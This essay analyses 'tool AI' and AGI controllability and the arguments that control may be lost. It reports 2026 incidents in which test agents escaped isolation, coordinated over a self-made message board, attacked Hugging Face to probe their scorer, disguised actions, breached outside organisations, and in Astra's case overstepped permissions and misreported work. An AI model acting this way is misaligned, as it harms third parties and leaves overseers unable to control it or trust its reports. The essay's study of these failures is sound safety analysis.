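The evidence would have to include numbers. The Hopium Wars gives the limit for jet engine failure as 0.0001% per hour, or one in a million hours, and the limit for a nuclear meltdown as 0.0001% per year. In the debate, Tegmark put the meltdown limit at one in 10,000 years, which is a hundred times as high. Someone would also have to choose a limit for AGI, and the essay doesn't suggest one.

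Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, who had helped write the US government's AI Action Plan and had not yet joined OpenAI. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said the aviation regulator asks a manufacturer for positive facts about the parts, such as whether the metal in the turbine blades meets a certain standard, rather than for proof that its plane won't crash. Tegmark answered that the government wants to know how many hours the plane flies between failures, and that companies can reach the target however they like.

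Both descriptions fit aviation, because engineers understand how a cracked blade makes an engine fail. Nobody has a comparable theory of how the parts of a language model produce its behaviour. An AI company can therefore establish little about a model's safety by certifying its parts, and it can't test the whole model for long enough to assess very rare failures.

Ball also argued that people can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. This complicates the comparison with drugs, because a drug company makes its drug before it asks to sell it, whereas Tegmark would restrict even the development of AGI that might be uncontrollable. Ball feared that the one group with permission to do the research would end up with a monopoly. Tegmark pointed to biology, where scientists may study dangerous germs, but only in special laboratories and with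 approval. That model is reasonable as long as the laboratory can contain what it studies. In 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked its way out of an internal test and into four other organisations, as Tegmark recounts in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, so the industry would need much better laboratories before it could follow that model.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

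Control is hard to observe, so a warning sign that people can see before a system goes on sale would help. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes one by reading "AGI" as autonomous general intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. Only humans currently combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and an AI that did so could replace them.

*Keep The Future Human* describes systems with just one of these properties as the least worrying. Its examples are a program that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and DeepMind's AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and people will have to work hard to manage them. Aguirre would keep the Gate closed to systems that score high on all three.

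The combination matters because each missing property gives people a different way to control the system. If it lacks autonomy, a person decides what to do with its output. If it lacks generality, it can't use methods from outside its field to get around an obstacle. If it lacks intelligence, people can usually outthink it. To control a system that has all three, people would need something else, such as a proven limit on what it can do.

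Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are automatically safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill its user, but it does nothing until someone starts it, and training and a good guard remove much of the danger. A pet tiger may be gentle for years, but its behavior depends on what it wants, which its owner can't redesign.

The comparison is less helpful for systems in between. A guide dog also acts on its own and has its own wants, yet blind people trust it with their lives, partly because trainers have long experience of how guide dogs behave. Acting independently doesn't rule out control if people have good enough evidence about the agent.

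The three properties tend to rise together. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and the short loop that turns a chatbot into an agent supports his point. As possible remedies, he mentions training systems that are bad at planning ahead or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make a system much less useful, since "how do I fix this?" is one of the main things people ask.

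Aguirre's more promising idea is to get general ability from a composite system, much like Drexler's services. In a hospital, for example, ordinary software would work alongside several AI models, and a doctor would approve each treatment. Some of the models could be black boxes, but none would be close to an AGI. Only the whole system would be both general and highly capable. Aguirre wants the parts to communicate in a form that people can follow, even if another form would be more efficient.

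Like Drexler's services, composite systems might turn into something like an AGI, with goals that nobody gave it. Karl von Wendt argues for narrow AI in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, but he concedes that this might happen when narrow AIs work together. Keeping each part simple doesn't prevent it. The doctor's approval and the readable messages offer more protection, but a busy hospital would be tempted to drop both.

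### Six systems under two tests

Neither Aguirre nor Tegmark provides a scale for the three properties, so the ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Can people control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route planner** | Low | Low | High at one task | Yes |
| **AlphaFold** | Low | Low | Superhuman at one task | Yes |
| **Self-driving car** | High | Low | High at driving | Yes, if its maker can show a low enough crash rate |
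| **Chat-only general model** | Low | High | High | They can ignore it or switch it off, but can't reliably predict its answers |
| **Coding agent with system access** | Medium to high | Fairly high | High | Only within limits that it can't get around |
| **Large group of cooperating agents** | High | High | High | Nobody has shown that they can |

Aguirre's test and Tegmark's give mostly the same results for the route planner, AlphaFold and the car. Under both tests, nobody should release the large group of agents today.

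Aguirre and Tegmark disagree about the chat-only model. Aguirre would allow it with care because it has two of the properties, and he lists smart, general, passive oracles among the things people could still build. Tegmark's rule would require its developer to provide a numerical guarantee that it rarely gives dangerous answers. Yampolskiy doubts that today's safeguards amount to control, because many of them only filter what a model has already started to produce (Viet Nam News). If he is right, a strict regulator would have to take most chatbots off the market.

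The coding agent is harder to classify because software can do so many things, such as send emails, move money or start another AI. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as tools, but an assistant with an administrator's password comes close to having all three properties. Whether the agent passes Tegmark's test would depend on its permissions. If it can only edit a sealed copy of a project, and a programmer decides which changes to keep, the company might be able to show that it controls the agent. If the agent has the administrator's password, the company probably couldn't show that. Yampolskiy wouldn't call the agent a tool in either case, because he thinks the trouble starts when an AI acts on its own.

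Counting properties can also make a system look safer than it is. Knight Capital's router, much like Aguirre's auction program, was autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. It would have been among the least worrying systems on his list, but its owners couldn't stop it in time.

The opposite error is also possible, because an AGI that people could control would have all three properties but still be a tool by Tegmark's definition. In the comments on The Hopium Wars, he writes of "increasingly powerful yet controllable tool AGI". Aguirre thinks that people could not control superhuman, autonomous, general AI in any meaningful way, so he wouldn't expect such a case to arise. They disagree about whether such control is possible, and neither definition settles that question.

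Tegmark has since adopted the three properties. In a talk in Lisbon, he described controllable tools as systems with one or two of them, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an AI-written summary of a transcript. If this were a strict definition, an AGI could never become a tool, which would contradict his essay. It makes more sense as a rule of thumb about which systems people can control today.

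The two tests work best together. A regulator can roughly judge a system's properties early and use them to decide how much evidence of control to demand. The regulator would also need to ask what the system is connected to, because otherwise software like Knight Capital's trading system would face hardly any checks.

### Whether "tool" is a new name for "safe AI"

Gordon Worley, a reader of Tegmark's essay, told him that people who hear "tool AI" think of something like a hammer, which helps them but does nothing by itself. Tegmark's definition doesn't mention agency, so a system that operated independently could still qualify if people controlled it in some unspecified sense. Worley found the term confusing and thought it was a new name for what others already called safe, aligned or controllable AI. He felt that Tegmark's solution amounted to "build AI safely", with too little detail to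 act on.

Worley is right about the confusion. Karnofsky's meaning was more than ten years old by then, and it leads people to expect a much stricter policy than Tegmark proposes. Tegmark also sometimes applies the term too broadly. He classes today's military AI as tool AI because military leaders don't want to lose control of their technology. But no company wants to lose control of its software either, and it still happens, as it did at Knight Capital.

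The charge that "tool AI" is only a rebrand of "safe AI" is weaker, because Tegmark's term excludes some systems that "safe AI" allows. The grid AGI with good aims that nobody could overrule might be safe, but it wouldn't be a tool. Tegmark blurs this distinction, though, when he writes that companies would profit once they found out how AGI can be "controlled/aligned". If alignment alone were enough to make an AGI a tool, Worley would be right that the term is only a rebrand.

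Worley also asked about the harm that tools can do while people control them. Tegmark replied that society already limits who can use dangerous but controllable things, such as plastic explosives, and could do the same with AI. That's sensible, but it means that a product isn't safe to sell just because it's a tool, so the regulator would have to check the buyer as well.

### Circularity

Another reader objected that defining tool AI as "AI that we can control" begs the question. The difficulty is easier to see when Tegmark's case is set out in steps:

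1. Tool AI is AI that people can control.
2. Tool AI can provide almost everything that people want from AI.
3. Therefore people can have almost everything they want from AI without losing control.

The first step is true by definition, so the argument depends on the second. The definition guarantees that tools are controllable, but not that there are enough useful ones. If only a system beyond anyone's control could find cures for most cancers, for example, that system wouldn't be tool AI, and the second step would be much less plausible.

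The reader accepted that people can control AlphaFold, because it works in a narrow field. But many people want an assistant that manages their daily tasks, and nobody knows how risky a very capable one would be. A commenter asked where o1-preview, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, would fit. It was hard to see how anyone could give a confident numerical guarantee for it, so a country that followed Tegmark might have to ban it and abandon that whole line of research.

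The best available answer is Tegmark's reply to Worley that an AI wouldn't meet the standards without a quantitative guarantee, which the company, not the regulator, would have to provide. "Build only controllable AI" becomes a real policy once there is a test that a product can fail, just as "sell only safe drugs" means almost nothing until a regulator specifies what a trial must measure and who has to pay for it.

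This answer works wherever such a test exists. Carmakers can count crashes and drug researchers can count deaths, but there is no agreed way to count losses of control by a general assistant, partly because the worst ones may happen only once. Another commenter compared scoring an AI's reliability to giving your uncle an honesty coefficient. Insurers do estimate the risk of dishonesty when they cover firms against dishonest staff, but they have records of many comparable employees, whereas a new model may behave quite differently from the last one.

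In the debate, Ball suggested that if Tegmark could describe a test that would reassure him and get enough credible people to support it, the AI companies would probably run it without a law. This is a fair challenge, because someone who wants companies to meet a standard should help write it. Tegmark could fairly reply that the lack of a good test is a reason not to release the product. Both positions are reasonable, but Tegmark's rule would then effectively ban advanced general AI until somebody invents the test. He may well want that, but "go full steam ahead with tool AI" makes his rule sound much more permissive.

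Yampolskiy wants developers to prove that their products meet safety guarantees "under all circumstances", which hardly any car or medicine could do. Tegmark's less demanding version would help because it allows a small, stated risk, so at least some useful products could pass.

### Tools that help to build something uncontrollable

Someone can use a tool AI to make something that doesn't stay under control. As one reader of the essay put it, "A benign superassistant is one query away from outputting world-ending code." The assistant would still be a tool by Tegmark's definition, because it would have done exactly what somebody asked. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted superassistants but allow more limited ones, which could still be incredibly helpful.

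Limits of this kind are easiest to set when dangerous requests look different from ordinary ones, as a request for a nerve gas recipe does. Requests for code to train an AI are harder to single out, because programmers write such code every day for harmless products. A limited assistant could also write one harmless-looking part at a time for a user who knew how to put the parts together.

Tegmark's rule would also require approval for the system that the assistant helped to build. The objection is most serious when people ignore the rule or can remove an assistant's limits. Keep The Future Human warns that once a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safety measures. Aguirre concludes that governments need to strongly restrict what developers release publicly. This would solve much of the problem, but some perfectly controllable tools would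 then have to stay on their owners' servers because of what other people might do with them.

### What people would give up by waiting

Tegmark claims that tools can do almost everything people are currently excited about using AI for, from cutting road deaths to speeding up the development of clean energy. He thinks AGI would add little for now and would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he claims more cautiously that people can do "so much" of what they want with controllable tools. Aguirre expects people to lose "surprisingly little" by relying on tools instead of AGI. He argues that physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, because there are human ones who would be glad to have better instruments.

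The good record of narrow systems supports this. AlphaFold, for example, used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Von Wendt thinks AlphaFold is worth more to humanity than language models, and he points out that cars, planes and washing machines changed the world although each does only one kind of job.

But protein folding suited a narrow system unusually well, because researchers had many known structures to train it on and a clear way to score its answers. Many problems have neither. Even driving needs more generality than it seems to. Aguirre notes that a car must understand a great deal about the world before it is reliable enough to trust. Von Wendt admits that developing a separate AI for each purpose might be harder and more expensive than building one AGI that did the rest by itself. He also accepts that a network of narrow AIs could not match an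 aligned superintelligence.

How much people would lose therefore depends on which systems regulators let them keep. If general chat models count as tools, the loss looks modest for some years. The economist Michael Webb, whom Aguirre quotes, thinks GPT-4-level models could power 20 or 30 years of incredible growth, even if nobody trained anything bigger. General models have also begun to do original work without needing autonomy. In a Democracy Now! interview, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that found an original proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If a strict regulator banned chat models for lack of a guarantee, people would lose all of this, and "almost everything" would be much too optimistic.

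Ball worried that any ban would also prohibit systems people want. He expected that by about 2030 an AI might have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, packed a century of scientific progress into five or ten years, and become a better lawyer and programmer than any human, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. He also thought regulation preserves old assumptions. For example, drug trials test one treatment on a large group, although cancers differ so much between patients that many people may need their own treatment. Tegmark could answer that a flawed drug regulator is still better than none, and Ball agreed that somebody has to test drugs before people take them.

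Aguirre accepts that waiting has a real downside, because it will take longer to cure all diseases. He argues that waiting is still the better choice, since people can build AGI later and almost everyone will still benefit, while a disaster would be permanent. But "almost everyone" leaves out any of the more than a billion people who will die over the next 20 years whom AGI could have saved.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the deaths from delaying AGI with the risk of losing control of it. Suppose AGI would save 10 million more lives a year than tools can, and people wait 20 years for it. The delay would lead to 200 million more deaths. If losing control of an AGI would kill all 8 billion people now alive, waiting breaks even when it lowers the chance of that by 2.5 percentage points, because 200 million is 2.5% of 8 billion. If tools could save nine-tenths of those extra lives,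 the number of deaths from the delay would fall to 20 million and the break-even point to 0.25 points.

In the debate, Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01%, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. Removing a risk of that size would save 800,000 lives on average, which isn't enough to justify the delay even if tools provide nine-tenths of the benefits. Someone who puts the chance at 10%, and thinks 20 years of research would halve it, should wait even if tools provide none of the benefits.

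## Uncontrolled AGI and how control could be lost

Estimates of the danger can differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because people disagree about how easily an AGI could get out of control. The phrase "uncontrolled AGI" makes this disagreement harder to settle because it has three meanings, each of which is a separate claim that needs different evidence.

### What evidence each claim needs

Suppose an AGI runs a country's power grid, and a critic says nobody has shown that the engineers control it. This is a claim about evidence. To support it, the critic only has to find an important gap in the developer's tests and proofs, such as a failure to cover an attempt to shut the AGI down for good. The claim could be true even if the AGI would obey every order it ever received.

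"No method could control it" is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet, so a single working method would refute it. A list of failed attempts is weak evidence for the claim, since people failed to build aeroplanes for centuries before they succeeded. The claim needs a proof or an argument from some general limit, and it has to specify what kind of control is impossible and over what kind of system.

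To establish that an AGI has escaped control, someone has to show what limit people had set, when the AGI went past it, and that people couldn't enforce the limit at the time. People must also have had control before then. An AGI that nobody had ever controlled would be uncontrolled without having escaped. Chin and colleagues cite one argument that people never had control of any AI and so can't lose it, but that goes too far for systems that people routinely stop and restart. They also cite a proposal to judge losses of control by how severe they are and how long they last, which would distinguish a billing program that misbehaves for ten minutes from a power grid that people never regain control of.

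If no method could control an AGI, nobody will ever show that they control it. But such a method might exist even if nobody ever shows this. An escape wouldn't prove that control is impossible either, because more careful people might have prevented it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran difficult hacking tests on several models, using computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents, each of which should have worked alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

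Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

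How long OpenAI lost control for depends on which date you count from. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity at the time, but the people who led the response in July didn't understand its significance. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the agents' message board, and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained both internet access and a message board. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, 11 days later and nearly eight weeks after the first unintended access.

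Hugging Face regained control of its systems first, having detected and contained the intruder by 16 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Hugging Face suspected an AI agent, but OpenAI didn't identify its own models as the source until the following week (NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model that had driven most of the attack. It also paused some training and began to require automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and tests with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

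Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. That's fair, since OpenAI failed to direct or limit them for days. But the loss of control was partial, because OpenAI could still stop them once it knew what they were doing.

Some commentators treat the incident more like a failure of ordinary technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents caused by interactions between the parts of a complex system. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames management. Both readings have some merit, and OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signs, much as Knight Capital should have read its warning emails.

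Unlike Knight's router, which had no representation of what its owners wanted, the agents often described the attack in their reasoning as unauthorised or unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack still joined in quickly. A few refused. One agent stopped because the attack might harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This was not a tool malfunction, and replacing a faulty part wouldn't have fixed it.

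None of the three categories fits what happened. The agents weren't tools in Tegmark's sense, because OpenAI didn't control them, and few people would call them AGIs. It's also unclear what a regulator should have tested. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone, so a regulator that approved each agent separately would have missed much of the danger. A graded scale suits the case better, such as the Institute for Security and Technology's, which runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the mechanisms people rely on for control are fundamentally compromised.

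Even the record of events is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, studied mostly one week of activity, and allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information from their report. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions, apparently to fool the scorer. Anyone who uses logs to show when an AI escaped also has to show that the AI couldn't alter the logs.

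### The Anthropic breaches and the shelved Astra model

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The first breach happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) also reports that one model's malicious software ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

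Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on what evidence the models had that their targets were real. If a developer tells a model to hack a practice target and accidentally connects it to a real company, the model may be doing exactly what it was told. That is closer to an owner misdirecting a tool. If the model had good evidence that the company was real and continued, the case looks more like OpenAI's.

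A shorter escape followed at OpenAI on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, reached a public chatbot. An alarm alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Detection had improved greatly since July, but the response was slower than the new 30-minute standard, if the alert was severe enough for that standard to apply.

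OpenAI had planned to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after its own tests. The model never escaped, but it sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI's narrower test, in which an Astra model never went beyond its authorised target, hadn't revealed these problems.

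Astra is an example of a model whose control was not demonstrated. People could still stop it, but OpenAI couldn't show that customers could keep it within the limits they set. OpenAI's decision resembles Tegmark's approval rule, except that the company itself chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the results.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Persistence also drove the July attack, in which agents kept working on tasks that had no solution. Customers want an agent that gets past obstacles, so its developer has to teach it which ones to respect. For example, the agent should try to work around a missing file, but it may need to stop if it lacks a permission.

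### Why loss of control might be the default

In each of these cases, people could still switch the system off. The argument that people will eventually lose control for good runs as follows:

1. Training does not fix a system's aims precisely.
2. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down, so a capable system will tend to seek the first and avoid the second.
3. People's oversight gets weaker as the system's abilities move further beyond their own.
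4. People who lose control to a more capable system may be unable to regain it.
5. Therefore, unless someone finds a way to prevent it, building ever more capable AGI will probably end in a lasting loss of control.

Training rewards behaviour, and an AGI with bad aims can run a power grid for years exactly as one with good aims would. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep The Future Human, Aguirre compares this to psychopaths who know how people expect them to behave and comply when it suits them.

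Training can reinforce behavior that nobody wanted, so the argument that AI could develop its own goals doesn't depend on those goals appearing from nowhere. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, and that the training reinforced it. An essay in Persuasion disputes the argument, calling it preposterous that AI would grow its own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

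A better objection is that an agent's aims don't have to match ours exactly, since companies already rely on employees whose aims differ from the owners'. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. But with enough agents, some would probably still attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent in ten would attack something without these safeguards and one in 1,000 with them. A company running 20,000 agents would still have about 20 attackers. A single agent can also involve others, as in July, when one set up the message board that the others joined.

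The claim about resources and shutdown extends the grid AGI's reason for disabling its off switch to goals in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* predicts that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will acquire computing power and defend itself against interference. Aguirre compares this to companies, which pursue profit but also come to seek political power because it helps them weaken regulations.

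An AI could want more resources without trying to take over the world. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would have to choose a plan partly because it leads to takeover, and would need a realistic chance of success. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. But cooperation makes most sense between parties that can help or hurt each other, so this argument is reassuring about an AGI roughly as powerful as humanity, but much less so about one that no longer needs people.

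In the July attack, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which supports half of the claim. Others volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs. This conflicts with the argument about shutdown, unless their aim had become the group's success.

The first reason human oversight could weaken is speed. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a company where everyone else works 100 times faster. By the time the chief executive has read a report on Monday's decisions, the staff have done months of further work. If their advice keeps turning out well, the chief executive ends up just clicking "yes, go ahead".

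But oversight can also improve. The essay in Persuasion points out that users can now read a chatbot's reasoning in plain language, which makes the chatbot easier to follow than older software. OpenAI calculates that its monitors of such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had they been switched on for those tests. This is good evidence that people can oversee systems that work much faster than they do, but such oversight depends on models continuing to reason in words, and Brockman expects them to do less of that.

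Developers also hope to use each generation of AI to oversee the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that gets a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors, who has no particular reason to care about the fern. Unlike the fern, developers can inspect each step, at least at first, and stop if the instructions are getting lost. The later steps are more worrying because people would have to take them on trust.

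*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that a more capable newcomer often locks in a system that the original inhabitants cannot undo. Many colonies did eventually win independence, but they won it from other humans, often after generations. Today's AI depends on power stations and chip factories that people run, though people will have less control over the factories if they hand those over to AI too. Aguirre accepts that a rogue AI might do little harm if people could still shut it down. But a society could become so dependent on its AI that turning it off would be like turning off the internet.

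The conclusion holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). That doesn't justify saying that people will lose control, but it is far too high to ignore when the loss might be permanent.

### Whether full control is impossible

Aguirre makes a stronger claim about superintelligence in *Control Inversion*, a paper that Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises in his newsletter *Import AI 435*. A tool gives its user power, but Aguirre argues that AI will increasingly "absorb power" instead as it becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous. A company or country that built superintelligence to gain power would then be in conflict with something faster and more capable than itself.

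Power could move in this way without a rebellion. A minister who can't follow the grid AGI's plans, and has no engineers left who could run the grid without it, may still have the legal right to overrule it. Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people have lost control if they hold it in name but can't exercise it. By that standard, the loss of control that *Control Inversion* describes could happen even with a well-behaved AGI. It isn't inevitable, because the country could keep training engineers and regularly run the grid by hand, but it would have to keep paying for this even in years when nothing went wrong.

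Aguirre supports the stronger claim with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In a simple version, a system can go wrong in D ways and its controller has R possible responses. If, under any given response, every fault leads to a different outcome, then

number of possible outcomes ≥ D / R

If a system can have 12 faults and its controller has only 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain possible, so the controller can't always get the one they want. A superintelligence could act in far more ways than people could respond to. Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. The fern would fail even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants.

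The law is a good reason to doubt that people could steer a superintelligence in detail. It doesn't rule out stopping one, because a working off switch stops the machine whatever the fault. People would still need to know when to use the switch and be able to live without the machine. In July, OpenAI was able to stop its agents all along but didn't realise it needed to.

Yampolskiy claims that full control of AI is impossible. One argument in his *On Controllability of AI* uses the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys this order has disobeyed, and one that disobeys it has obeyed, so no AI can follow every order that people might give. The argument is valid, but it proves very little, because no employee could follow the order either and the order "switch off" contains no such paradox.

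Yampolskiy's argument from the four kinds of control is more substantial. If an AI must either carry out unsafe orders or overrule people, people can't have both complete control and complete safety. But they have neither with cars or medicines, and they get by with enough of both. To show that AGI can't meet this lower standard, Yampolskiy would need evidence about how often particular limits fail.

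Aguirre writes only that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches" a mathematical fact, because the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics. He hopes that a general AI built by entirely different methods might have provable safety properties. He also allows that people might be able to manage an autonomous general AI only about as capable as a human expert, since they more or less manage each other. His claim that control is impossible therefore covers superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and the case against AGI depends on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

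### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to inferring power, the ability to change one's environment, from capability. A brilliant prisoner may have much less power than a dull president. Similarly, how many homes the grid AGI can disconnect depends on the access people give it, not just on its intelligence.

People can therefore limit an AI's power without perfecting its aims. They can audit what it does and give it only the access each job needs, which security engineers call least privilege. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of these limits are outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They think control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also expect risks to arise from deploying AI rather than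 developing it, which would give institutions many chances to step in.

This would be a strong answer to the argument that humans will lose control by default, because it accepts that AIs may have bad aims and become very capable. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", although she thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons. She objects that they infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI resembles earlier technologies, when a technology unlike any other could also spread slowly.

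The July attack is a harder test of their view. OpenAI hadn't given the agents internet access or any way to talk to each other, but within weeks they had both, along with administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Software usually enforces permissions, so an AI that is good enough at hacking can use that capability to gain power nobody gave it. The harm also happened during development, before any customer had used the main model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to be enough.

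Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had left out precautions it already knew how to take. Its monitors were off and its product safeguards weren't in place, and using them required no breakthrough. That is a fair argument that control is possible, but only weak support for the claim that it isn't hard, since one of the richest AI companies in the world failed at it for weeks.

How well a limit holds also depends on what enforces it. An AI that can hack may be able to give itself a password, but it can't hack through an unplugged cable, and if it needs a second official's signature, it would have to deceive that person. Independent institutions can also help, because an AI that gets past one organisation's defences still has to get past another's. Hugging Face reported the intruder three days before OpenAI's alarm went off, although by then the agents had already taken passwords from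 its systems.

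## Using the categories in law, policy and contracts

Regulators, courts and auditors can only help to control AI if the rules specify which systems to examine. A category of AI can support such a rule if people can tell in advance which systems belong to it, if developers can't easily move their systems out of it without making them safer, and if it is closely tied to the harm that the rule should prevent. A weight limit on a bridge works in this way because officials can weigh a lorry before it crosses, the driver can't make it lighter without unloading something, and too much weight can break the bridge.

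### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*, but the order doesn't use it in that sense. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to everything that US law already defined as AI. That definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so both Google Maps and GPT-6 Astra are now "Super Intelligence" in federal reports.

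This category is easy to apply in advance, and nobody has a reason to game it, because the order puts no obligations on private companies. But the category isn't tied to any particular harm, and it would become a problem if Congress attached duties to the new term without narrowing it.

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. The order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and the White House had apparently not published one by early December. In late November, Trump announced that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but he didn't explain for whom (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*).

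Kratsios's task was unpromising because the definition has to reflect the abilities that the order describes, such as systems that "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". An inspector couldn't measure either ability, and neither has anything to do with whether people control the system. In any case, only Congress can change the statute.

### Bills that define superintelligence

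Members of Congress have written definitions of their own. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put one in a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It counts an AI as artificial superintelligence if the AI has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches towards broad objectives
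- it can match or exceed people across most cognitive domains or tasks
- it might be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control

The first two come close to Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The third adds control, but so loosely ("might", "could plausibly") that a good coding agent with access to its own software would probably meet it. The loose wording matters less because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would make developers submit their largest systems to testing by the Department of Energy, which would also draw up options in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

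Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, so their definition has to be much more exact. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. Within three weeks they had changed the definition. The version they introduced on 23 September covers AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity (Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). A hospital AGI that was only as good as the human staff would have been illegal under the first version, but the second would ban it only if it could destroy or disempower humanity.

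Both parts of the newer definition are hard to check in advance. Nobody has listed the domains that "most domains" refers to, and the grid of Morris and colleagues has the same problem. No laboratory can safely test whether an AI could overthrow a government. A developer would have to guess whether its system meets the definition, and some violations carry up to 20 years in prison, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

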